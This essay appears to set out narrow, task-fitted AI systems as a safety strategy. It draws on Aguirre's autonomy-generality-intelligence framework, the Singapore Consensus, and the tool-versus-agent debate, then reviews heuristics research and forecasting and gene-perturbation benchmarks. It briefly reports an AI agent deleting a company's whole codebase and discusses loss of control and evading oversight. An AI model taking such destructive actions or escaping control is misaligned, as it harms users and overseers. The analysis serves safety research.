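# Fitting AI Capability to the Task: Narrow Systems as a Safety Strategy

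## What it means to fit a system's capability to its task

Most AI safety research studies how to make capable, general systems behave well. Another proposal is to give each AI system only the capability its job needs, instead of deploying one general system everywhere. Computer security has a similar rule, that administrators should grant each program only the permissions it needs to run. The AI proposal goes further by limiting a system's abilities as well as its permissions.

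A biology laboratory that wants to know the shape of a protein could use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, which takes the protein's amino-acid sequence and returns three-dimensional coordinates with a confidence estimate for each part. Or it could ask a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, which can search the literature for a known structure, write code that calls a structure predictor, explain the result and draft an order for the next experiment. Both routes may produce much the same coordinates. But the assistant can also write a convincing phishing email, give advice on growing a pathogen if its safeguards fail, and spend the laboratory's money if somebody connects it to the accounts. The narrow-systems strategy counts these extra abilities as a drawback, since they don't help find the protein's shape.

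A system's niche is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions it is intended for. AlphaFold's niche is roughly predicting protein structures from amino-acid sequences for scientists who will treat the predictions as hypotheses. A system is niche-fitted if its capabilities stay roughly within what its niche requires. Fit therefore depends on both the system and the job, so the same system can fit one job and far exceed what another requires. A general assistant may be a reasonable fit for a public library's enquiry desk, where nobody can list the questions in advance.

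### Three separate distinctions

People easily confuse "narrow" with "simple" and "general" with "autonomous", and the strategy is hard to assess when they do.

The terms "narrow" and "general" describe how many tasks a system covers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI as AI deliberately trained for one task or a small set, which needs retraining to do anything else. General-purpose AI handles a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't trained for. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, treats the two as points on a continuum.

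People disagree about whether language models are narrow. Some call them narrow because they only predict words. Aguirre disagrees, arguing that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classifies most foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) as narrow because it measures narrowness as dependence on human tuning. On this measure, a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. This may be a sensible way to measure how far a system can adapt by itself, but it seems wrong for safety, since a model that engineers have laboriously tuned to a thousand tasks can still do all of them.

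Breadth is also separate from skill. A Google DeepMind framework, summarised by ESSEC Metalab, classifies systems in a grid, with performance levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" as rows and narrow or general as columns. A chess program that no human can beat counts as superhuman but narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task, even an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad capacities beyond it.

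"Simple" and "complex" describe how a procedure works. A simple procedure is a decision rule with few inputs and few or no fitted parameters, which are numbers adjusted to match past data. A heuristic is a simple procedure designed to use only part of the available information. AlphaFold is narrow but complex, because it does one thing using a neural network with many millions of fitted parameters. A procedure can also be simple and broad. "Do what most people around you are doing" is a very simple rule that people apply to restaurants, schools and clothes.

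Tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves them to act, while an agent chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Aguirre describes a range from passive tools to autonomous agents. A robotic lawn mower is partway toward the agent end, although it is narrow and not very competent. A general chat assistant with no access to other software is broad but passive. Aguirre also uses "Tool AI" more broadly for any AI under guaranteed human control, including some narrow agents.

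### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's main contribution to the debate is a diagram with three overlapping circles. AGI is usually short for artificial general intelligence, but here the letters stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Each property is a circle, and the danger zone is where all three overlap. The examples in the table come from *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, and from *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities that adopted the diagram.

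| System | Autonomy | Generality | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | high | low | high |
| Highly capable general "oracle" that only answers questions | low | high | high |
| Full AGI | high | high | high |

Aguirre argues that the combination of autonomy, generality and competence matters more than any one of them because of how it affects predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but its scope and behaviour are predictable because it only plays chess. With a general system, the results, scope and behaviour all become unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text and found that it had acquired abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Autonomy then turns unforeseen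 outputs into unforeseen actions, and competence makes those actions more likely to succeed. Removing any one of the three properties leaves some check in place. With a passive system, a person still decides whether to act on its answers. A narrow system has no skill at evading oversight unless its task happens to provide it, and an incompetent system tends to fail at whatever it attempts.

This argument rests on a handful of well-chosen examples, and the ratings in the table are judgements that nobody has measured on a common scale. The argument is also limited to loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. That is the risk *The Singapore Consensus* rates as negligible for the future self-driving car, which could still kill a pedestrian. *Engineering the future* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger and concedes that being a tool does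 not make a system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe. Systems with two of the properties have wider uses than systems with one, and Aguirre thinks they carry higher risk and will take major effort to manage.

*The Singapore Consensus* came out of a conference in April 2025, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading AI companies and government safety institutes, discussed a draft. It calls for research on each property in the diagram: ways to train systems with little or no agency, restrict a system's generality to a domain, and limit its competence within a domain. One way to restrict generality is unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability that a model already has.

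The 2026 edition, which followed a second meeting that May, keeps this scheme but changes some of the substance. Under autonomy, the emphasis has moved from training systems that lack agency to sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can access. The motivating example is an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A sandbox might well have contained the damage, but it fits a system's permissions to the task without changing its capabilities. Under generality, the edition reports that unlearning has made models safer but less useful for some beneficial purposes, and that robust removal has been a persistent challenge.

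The passage on intelligence comes closest to the fitting strategy. It notes that people very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence, since much of what they ask of chat systems is simple facts, summaries and brainstorming. It therefore calls for ways of using systems whose intelligence matches both the difficulty and the danger of each use. These two standards can conflict, because difficulty determines the minimum capability a job requires and danger determines the maximum it is prudent to supply. For summarising the minutes of a meeting, the minimum is far below the maximum, and a small model will do. For designing a vaccine against a lethal virus, the minimum may exceed the maximum. Fitting then cannot make the job safe, and somebody has to decide whether to do it at all, and with what safeguards.

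Both editions concern mainly general-purpose AI, and the later one places self-driving cars out of scope because they are narrow. Their aims therefore mostly involve limiting the capabilities of general systems rather than building systems that are narrow from the start, such as AlphaFold. According to the 2026 edition, frontier systems had instead become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and the methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities were not always reliable or competitive in practice.

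### Where the idea came from

Earlier writers had each proposed limiting one of these properties. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting autonomy. In a May 2011 exchange about the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, he asked Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn why a computer that could calculate the consequences of different actions could not just report them (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His model was Google Maps, where the user enters a destination, gets a route, adds a constraint, gets another route, and does the driving.

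Tallinn replied that such a system would be inherently unstable, because anyone could make it part of a powerful agent by connecting a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step and carries out the answer. Karnofsky thought that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting, and he worried more about a person using the advice to gain power. Events have favoured Tallinn on whether making such connections is easy and tempting. Developers can turn language models into agents by adding wrapper software, as Aguirre notes, and AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

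In that exchange Karnofsky used the existing term "Oracle AI". According to Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the word "tool" apparently first appeared two months later in a discussion of the exchange. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) then based a formal objection on it, that the institute appeared to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. A reader reposted the objection for separate debate as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

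K. Eric Drexler proposed limiting a system's knowledge instead of its intelligence. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes AI systems that can improve other AI systems, which did not exist at the time. Developers would first use such a system to produce the most compact program that can still learn well ("MDL" stands for "minimum description length"). Compression should remove vocabulary and the facts of biology, because they take up a lot of space and a learner can acquire them later. It should also remove any plan directed at the outside world, since a specific plan has to contain detailed facts about that world. Drexler cites human infants as evidence that a general learner can start without such content.

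Developers would then teach each copy of the compact learner one specialised field, keeping track of everything they put in. The resulting systems might prove theorems or design hypersonic aircraft at a superhuman level, without having any information about politics. Drexler noted that it can be very hard to judge what a system could infer from the knowledge it receives, and that safe components can form a risky whole. In 2019, he expanded the idea into a model of advanced AI as a collection of services. (Today "distillation" usually refers instead to training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.)

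The recent revival has extended the idea to ordinary procurement. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends a narrow tool whenever one can address the problem and developers have the data, methods and expertise to build it. This recommendation is based more on assurance than on preventing catastrophe. Developers build narrow tools around bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs, and can draw on decades of experience with safe deployment. In many cases, according to the paper, no viable narrow tool will exist because the training data are missing, the task is too new or development costs too much.

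### What the strategy has to show

Preferring narrow tools makes sense only if three claims hold. The first, competence, is that a fitted system does its job well enough that people lose little by choosing it over a general one. The second, safety, is that it is less dangerous than a general system in the same job. As Drexler saw, this claim must also cover many fitted systems working together. The third, stability, is that the system can stay fitted while the job's conditions change and competitors offer something broader. Some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false. Tallinn's worry about the oracle was largely about stability, because a system that only reports may be useful and harmless until somebody connects it to a program that acts.

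A large body of evidence about competence comes from research that has little to do with AI products. Researchers have long compared simple decision rules with complex ones, and the field of ecological rationality studies which procedures work well in which environments. When a simple rule predicts as well as a complex one, that counts against the assumption that leaving something out must reduce accuracy. This evidence bears on narrow AI only indirectly, however, because a narrow system need not be simple. A heuristic leaves out information about the problem at hand, whereas AlphaFold leaves out other problems and uses a great deal of information about its own. The success or failure of simple rules therefore doesn't show whether a narrow neural network can perform as well as a general one.

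## Why a simple rule can predict better than a complex one

In the late 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested that assumption about accuracy in a series of prediction contests, and simple rules won more often than they had expected. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review the results and use a standard idea from statistics to explain how leaving something out can reduce error even when information and computing time are plentiful.

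### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to a sample of past observations and then predicts new cases. Another sample would have produced a slightly different model and different predictions. Averaged over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn, the error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the model's average prediction when fitted to different samples. It comes from wrong assumptions, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

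A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low. But it also overfits, meaning that it fits the random quirks of its particular sample, which raises its variance.

A simple rule might have a bias² of 4 and a variance of 10/n, where n is the number of observations, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 100/n. Noise is the same for both, so it does not affect the comparison.

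| Observations | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 |
| 22 | 4 + 0.45 = 4.45 | 4.55 |
| 50 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 2 |

The two errors are equal when 4 + 10/n = 100/n, which gives n = 22.5. The simple rule therefore predicts better with 22 or fewer observations, and the flexible model predicts better with more. The simple rule's error can never fall below 4, however much data there is, while the flexible model's error keeps shrinking towards zero. Noise affects the result indirectly, because noisy observations make every fitted number less reliable. In ordinary regression, variance rises in proportion to noise. Doubling the noise would make the variances 20/n and 200/n, so the simple rule would predict better with fewer than 45 observations.

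The flexible model in this example makes no false assumptions and is right on average, yet with ten observations it is the worse choice. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 observations. Each extra degree improved the fit to the sample, but the error in predicting new observations fell only up to the fourth degree and then rose. They also built an artificial version in which the true curve was a cubic. A quadratic predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial there, even though only the tenth-degree polynomial can reproduce a cubic.

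### Take-the-best and tallying

Most of the contests used paired comparisons, such as judging which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. The forecaster knows several facts, called cues, about each object, and researchers usually code each cue as yes or no. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. It estimates all the weights together from past data, allowing for overlap between cues.

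Tallying gives every cue the same weight. It counts the cues that favour each object and picks the object with more, so the forecaster only has to know which way each cue points.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested on German cities in 1996, drops most of the cues as well. It has three steps:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the number of past pairs in which it pointed to the right object, divided by the number in which it pointed to either one.
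2. Stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Choose the object which that cue favours. If the objects do not differ on any cue, guess.

Suppose we use take-the-best to judge which of two German cities is larger, and the best cue is whether a city is the capital, followed by whether it has a major-league football team. If neither city is the capital and only one has a team, the rule picks the city with the team without using the remaining cues.

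In some environments, ignoring the remaining cues doesn't change the choice. Suppose a weighted sum uses four yes/no cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If city A has only the first cue and city B has the other three, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the first cue outweighs the other three combined. If the cities tie on the first cue, the second decides, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If they tie again, the third decides, because 2 is more than 1. As long as take-the-best searches the cues in order of their weights, it will always make the same choice as the weighted sum. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two methods can disagree. City B now scores 6 and city A scores 4, but take-the-best still picks A.

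*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) describes two other situations in which take-the-best and a weighted sum must make the same choice. One is dominance, where one object is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. Any sensible weighted sum will pick the dominant object, and so will take-the-best, because the first difference it finds must favour that object. Dominance depends only on the two objects' cue values, so it can occur whatever the weights are.

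Cumulative dominance is a looser form of dominance. One object cumulatively dominates another if, as we count favourable cues from the top of the order down, its running total is never lower and is higher at some point. For example, a city with only the first cue cumulatively dominates a city with only the second. The exact weights don't matter as long as the first cue's weight is larger.

These conditions are common. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis by Özgür Şimşek of 51 natural datasets, in which at least one of the three held for 90% of decisions in the median dataset. The figure rose to 97% after Şimşek converted numerical cues to yes or no. A weighted sum can therefore seldom do much better than take-the-best. To predict better than regression, rather than just equally well, take-the-best needs lower variance, which it can have because regression must estimate many more numbers from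 the same limited sample.

### The 20-environment competition

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a comparison of prediction methods across 20 environments, including school dropout rates, house prices, motorway accidents and the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest, a procedure called cross-validation.

| Method | Average number of cues consulted | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
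|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression came first on the data it had already seen and last on new data. Its accuracy fell nine percentage points between the two tests, while each heuristic's fell four. Experienced decision theorists had not expected this. Audiences asked by Gigerenzer's group to guess the result usually said that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody said that it would do better. Simplicity alone did not produce the result, since a rule that checked the cues in random order and stopped at the first difference got only 65% right on new data.

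The margins are small, and parts of the set-up favoured the heuristics. In *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of the book that reported the contest, Collins points out that many of the environments contained only 10 to 30 objects and just two had more than 100. Regression was also limited to yes/no cues. When the original numbers were used, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three points.

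The results were even closer in a larger test. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) compared methods on 63 datasets, training each method on half of the objects. Logistic regression got 74.7% right, a decision-tree algorithm 74.6% and take-the-best 74.3%. Tallying came last with 72.5%, behind even a rule that used the same single cue for every decision (73.4%). On this evidence, the complex methods are more accurate than take-the-best with a moderate amount of data, but by less than half a percentage point.

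With only a handful of training examples, the ranking changed, and tallying was generally the most accurate. Tallying needs to learn only the direction of each cue, which takes few examples. If a cue points the right way 70% of the time, a forecaster who has seen one informative example has a 70% chance of having inferred its direction correctly. The next prediction is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is 83% of the accuracy possible when the cue's direction is known. Şimşek and Buckmann calculate that this proportion is at least 83% for any cue.

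### Learning curves, and where take-the-best loses

A single accuracy score doesn't show the effect of sample size, so Gigerenzer and Brighton plotted learning curves, which show accuracy on new cases as the training sample grows. On the German cities problem, take-the-best was more accurate than a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour method and two decision-tree algorithms at every sample size. Nick Chater and colleagues had tested it on the same problem in 2003 and found it less accurate than a neural network and other complex models once the training sample exceeded about 40% of the cities. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute that result to the inclusion of the training cases in the test cases, which rewards overfitting.

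They then changed one part of take-the-best to find out where its advantage came from. After choosing each cue, the altered "greedy" version re-ranks the remaining cues by their validity on the pairs still undecided. Accuracy fell to about the level of the complex rivals, even though it seems sensible to move a cue down the list if it mostly repeats an earlier one. Both versions stop at the first difference, so stopping early cannot explain the gap. The original does better because it doesn't try to estimate how the cues depend on one another, which is hard to do from a small sample.

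Ignoring these dependencies can still make predictions worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested both versions in two artificial environments. In the first, the cues were related like exam questions of increasing difficulty, where anyone who can answer one can also answer all the easier ones. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version there. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and their weights were noncompensatory, as in the 8, 4, 2, 1 example. The greedy version predicted better there, even though the environment should have suited take-the-best, which had zero bias in it.

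Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments. So inspecting the structure of a problem is not enough to choose a rule, because a rule can match its environment perfectly and still predict less accurately than one that is easier to learn reliably there.

### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

Those who raise the main objection accept that simple rules often win but dispute the explanation. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, began by reanalysing the house-price data from the 20-environment competition. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more. Take-the-best beat regression with 20 training comparisons but lost with 100. They argue that the small-sample result reflects a weakness of ordinary regression more than any benefit of ignoring information.

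In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a prior, an expectation about the answer before seeing the data, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so its estimates depend entirely on the data, even when the sample is small. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which is mathematically the same as a prior that all the weights are probably close to zero. A stronger prior pulls the weights further towards zero.

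Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the forecaster knows the direction of each cue in advance. They prove that as the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink but also become more equal to one another. Only relative weights matter for choosing between two objects, so at infinite strength the model becomes tallying. In a second model, the prior acts on the overlap between cues. At infinite strength, that model treats the cues as unrelated and, with a suitable decision rule, becomes take-the-best. Each heuristic is therefore one end of a scale with regression at the other.

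Parpart and colleagues ran their first model on the same 20 datasets with training samples of 10, 20 and (where the dataset was large enough) 115 comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every dataset and at every sample size. The second model also did best at intermediate strengths in all 20 datasets.

The worked example shows that averaging the predictions of a simple rule and a flexible model can give a lower error than either alone. At 22 observations, each has an error of about 4.5. Averaging halves the simple rule's bias from 2 to 1, so bias² falls from 4 to 1. The variance of the average is at most about 2, even if the random errors in the two predictions always go in the same direction, so the total error is at most about 3.

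Two details of the simulations limit what they prove. First, the researchers measured accuracy on test cases across a range of prior strengths. This showed that a good intermediate setting existed, but someone with only ten training comparisons would still have to find it. Second, the first model was given the cue directions, and ordinary regression beat tallying when it was given them too. Some of tallying's advantage in the original contest may therefore have come from regression getting the directions wrong.

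The heuristics researchers have answered this type of argument, though they were writing about a different model. In 2004, Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed that take-the-best and weighted sums are two settings of one general process. Wang and colleagues respond that almost anything is a special case of something more general, and that Einstein's e = mc² is "nothing but a polynomial of second degree". In their view, a general model is progress only if it is specific enough to be informative, and this one had not helped explain where each rule works.

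That seems a fair complaint about generalisation for its own sake, but it applies less to Parpart and colleagues, whose models are fully specified and led to a test in which the pure heuristics were outperformed. Heuristics are easier to defend on practical grounds. A doctor or a soldier can tally in their head and explain the result, whereas somebody has to choose and compute an intermediate prior. The two sides also agree more than the argument suggests, since Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias. They still disagree about whether it is ever best to discard information completely. For software, which can easily do the extra arithmetic, Parpart and colleagues have the stronger case.

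The bias–variance problem may not always favour narrow AI. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from it that a mind does better with many specialised tools than with one general-purpose tool whose many settings it must estimate from sparse data. But a modern general system has already been trained on an enormous amount of other material, which can serve as a prior for a new task if it is relevant. A narrow model trained from scratch on a few hundred cases could then have the higher variance.

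### The problem of choosing the rule

Philosophers have raised a different difficulty, which is how people come to have the right rule. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) argue in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* that studying heuristics can supply norms of good reasoning. In their view, people ought to use a simple rule in environments where it is accurate and they are able to use it.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* accepts that simple rules are easy to use but argues that they are hard to obtain. A person needs a collection of heuristics fitted to different environments, and an adaptation process that guaranteed even minimally rational results would need an astronomical amount of computation. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that the adaptive toolbox theory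 moves the hard computation from the individual mind to evolution without eliminating it.

With k cues, there are k! ways to order them and 2ᵏ ways to assign their directions, so even a rule that only checks ten cues one at a time has about 3.7 billion possible versions. No known method for finding the version that best fits a set of examples stays fast as the problem grows. Take-the-best avoids this search by ranking each cue separately, and Şimşek and Buckmann found that this loses little accuracy in most datasets. But ranking the cues doesn't show whether take-the-best is the right rule for the task.

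The objection concerns guarantees, and people often manage without one. An engineer can try five candidate rules on past cases and keep the best, which takes little computation. But this comparison also needs data, and simple rules have their biggest advantage where data are scarce. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), who are sympathetic to the programme, still list the choice of the appropriate heuristic among its open questions in *Ecological rationality and economics*.

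### Conditions that favour simple rules

The contests and the statistics do give some guidance about which kind of procedure to try first.

| | Try a simple rule | Try a flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | few past cases for each cue | many past cases for each cue |
| Noise | outcomes are hard to predict from the cues | outcomes follow the cues closely |
| Cues | cues largely repeat one another | cues carry separate information |
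| Stability | old data may no longer apply | the future resembles the data |

Early research on tallying gave rough thresholds for the first two rows. Tallying did well against regression when there were no more than about ten objects for each cue and the cues could explain at most half of the variation in the outcome. Which simple rule to try also depends on how much the cues differ in importance. Take-the-best suits problems in which a few cues matter far more than the rest. When the cues are about equally good, a rule that stops once two of them agree tends to do better.

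The last row has the least evidence behind it. A rule with no fitted numbers, such as dividing savings equally among the available funds, cannot carry over a past pattern that no longer holds. Take-the-best has less protection because its cue order comes from past data, and rules chosen to suit particular conditions can "overstay their welcome" when those conditions change, as Ortmann and Spiliopoulos put it. Giving old observations less weight is one remedy, but if nothing has changed, it wastes useful data and increases the variance.

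Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* similarly cautions that most comparisons between algorithms and human judgement took place in stable environments with at least some data, so they show little about how either would cope with a structural change.

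## Field tests of simple and complex procedures

When flu forecasters faced a structural change of this kind, a rule that uses a single number forecast more accurately than a model Google had built from millions of search queries. In other fields, simple rules have performed about as well as complex models or clearly worse.

### Flu: one number against Google's search data

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes that share each Friday for the week before, so estimates from searches could be available several days sooner. Google's engineers picked 45 search queries from 50 million by how well they matched the official figures for 2003 to 2007. In a first test on 2007–08, the estimates correlated at 0.97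 with the official figures. But the model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google expanded it to about 160 queries, and from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. After two more revisions, Google shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a "recency heuristic", which predicts that this week's share will equal the latest one reported by the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC revises its figures for weeks afterwards, so the researchers also ran the comparison with the first reports, which are all a forecaster would have had at the time. The average error was then 0.27 points for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. A regression with two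 fitted parameters, using the same latest figure as the heuristic, had an average error of 0.24.

The researchers blame changes in both the virus and people's search behavior. Google's model was trained on data from years when flu peaked in winter, but swine flu spread in the summer. News coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms out of curiosity.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepts the result but credits the rule's adaptability rather than its simplicity. Suppose the average share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5%. A model that still forecasts 2% will be about three percentage points too low every week until somebody updates it. The recency rule also misses the jump, but it forecasts 5% the next week. A complex model can adapt too, if its designers build it to. Because the rule adapts so fast, it carries last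 week's random fluctuation into the next forecast. It also always lags while an epidemic is growing exponentially.

Castle also cites work by Jurgen Doornik, who found that seasonal effects matter greatly for flu and that searches for terms such as "high fever" do help. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had tried a seasonal version of their rule, which copied the figure from a year earlier and had an error of 0.73. But that result only shows that last year's figure is a poor forecast by itself. It could still be useful when combined with newer information.

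*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Yang, Santillana and Kou, describes a linear regression model that combines recent official figures, figures from earlier seasons and about 100 search terms. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, so the model uses only about 14 search terms in a typical week. ARGO is refitted every week to the previous two years of data, which lets it shift weight between searches and official figures as their usefulness changes.

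Yang and colleagues report each method's error relative to the recency rule's. Converted to percentage points, the average errors are:

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| Recency rule | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Regression on the last three official figures | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| The same regression plus Google Flu Trends | 0.18 | 0.33 |
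| ARGO | 0.13 | 0.21 |

ARGO beat the recency rule in every flu season and during the swine flu outbreak. Yang and colleagues gave it only the data available up to each week, but they had the advantage of designing it after seeing how Google's model had failed.

Google's search data were also more useful than the model's reputation suggests. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) fed the model's estimates and the official figures for the previous three weeks into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This cut the squared error of Google's estimates by 44%, even excluding the 2012–13 season, when they were especially inaccurate. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first reports and available earlier.

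The recency rule beat a complex model that adapted badly, but it may not be the best model available. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), who support the rule, agree that hybrids deserve testing, though they found that adding the latest trend to their rule helped only slightly. Whether any of these forecasts is good enough depends on its use. In *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, Moss points out that one week's notice is too short for planning an outbreak response, and that officials often need to compare scenarios, such as an epidemic with and without face masks. The recency rule can't make such comparisons.

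### Gene perturbation: a dispute about how to keep score

Genes affect one another, so switching one off changes the activity of many others. Biologists can measure these changes in single cells, but testing every gene and combination is impractical. Several groups have therefore trained foundation models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

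Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models. In one task, the models had to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. They trained on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the researchers scored them on another 62 pairs. The simple baseline added the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that activating both raises it by 3.

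All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. That rule can't predict interactions, which are combined effects that differ from the sum of the individual effects, so a separate test measured whether the models could find them. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

In the other task, the models had to predict the effect of a single gene that was missing from their training data. The simplest method ignored which gene it was and predicted the average result of all the training experiments. None of the deep models consistently beat that average or a simple linear model. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from similar experiments on a different type of cell, so extra data helped, but only if it was the right kind.

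*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, published by Miller and colleagues in October 2025, argued that the scoring was at fault. Most genes hardly respond to a given perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by predicting very little change. Miller and colleagues tested whether each measure of accuracy could distinguish predictions that should score well from those that should score badly. Across 14 datasets, average squared error and one common correlation measure often could not. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear models, and in some cases the additive rule too.

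Two of the original authors, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), replied in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that every measure has problems, and listed the advantages and drawbacks of each. For example, scoring only the genes that respond most emphasizes the affected genes but leaves out every gene that stayed the same, so a model that wrongly predicts changes everywhere would not be penalized for its false alarms.

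Later studies support parts of both positions. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They also found little benefit from foundation models on the gene-pair dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, but they found clear differences on a larger dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error.

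That model used a database of known interactions between genes and their proteins instead of learning from single-cell data. It predicted by averaging the results for the most similar genes, a very simple method, and more elaborate methods did no better with the same information. Cole and colleagues work at GenBio AI, a company that develops biological foundation models, but this finding does not favor the most complex ones.

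*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) suggests why studies disagree. Simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases but do poorly on about 30%. On these harder cases, deep models are better at predicting which genes will respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Easy cases dominate most test sets, so an overall average hides this gain.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. For gene pairs, additive and linear baselines still often beat more complex models when the training data included one or both genes separately. But a deep model called PerturbNet was the best at identifying which genes would change.

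The most recent comparison covers single genes. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, ran eight methods on six datasets, and four of them show the range of results:

| Method | Correlation with the true changes | Overlap with the genes that changed most |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest using a catalogue of gene functions | 0.55 | 7.2% |
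| Average of the training experiments | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| GEARS, a deep network using the same catalogue | 0.45 | 6.3% |
| Large Perturbation Model, a deep network | 0.27 | 4.4% |

Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method on its default settings, which may have made some of them perform worse. They found another scoring error. Many models predict a single profile for each perturbation, and the usual software copies it once for every cell in the experiment. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence, so tiny predicted effects look significant.

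Some deep learning models now beat simple baselines here, but several well-known ones still do not on several common measures. Even the best method found only about 7% of the genes that changed most, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these predictions.

### Portfolios: dividing the money equally

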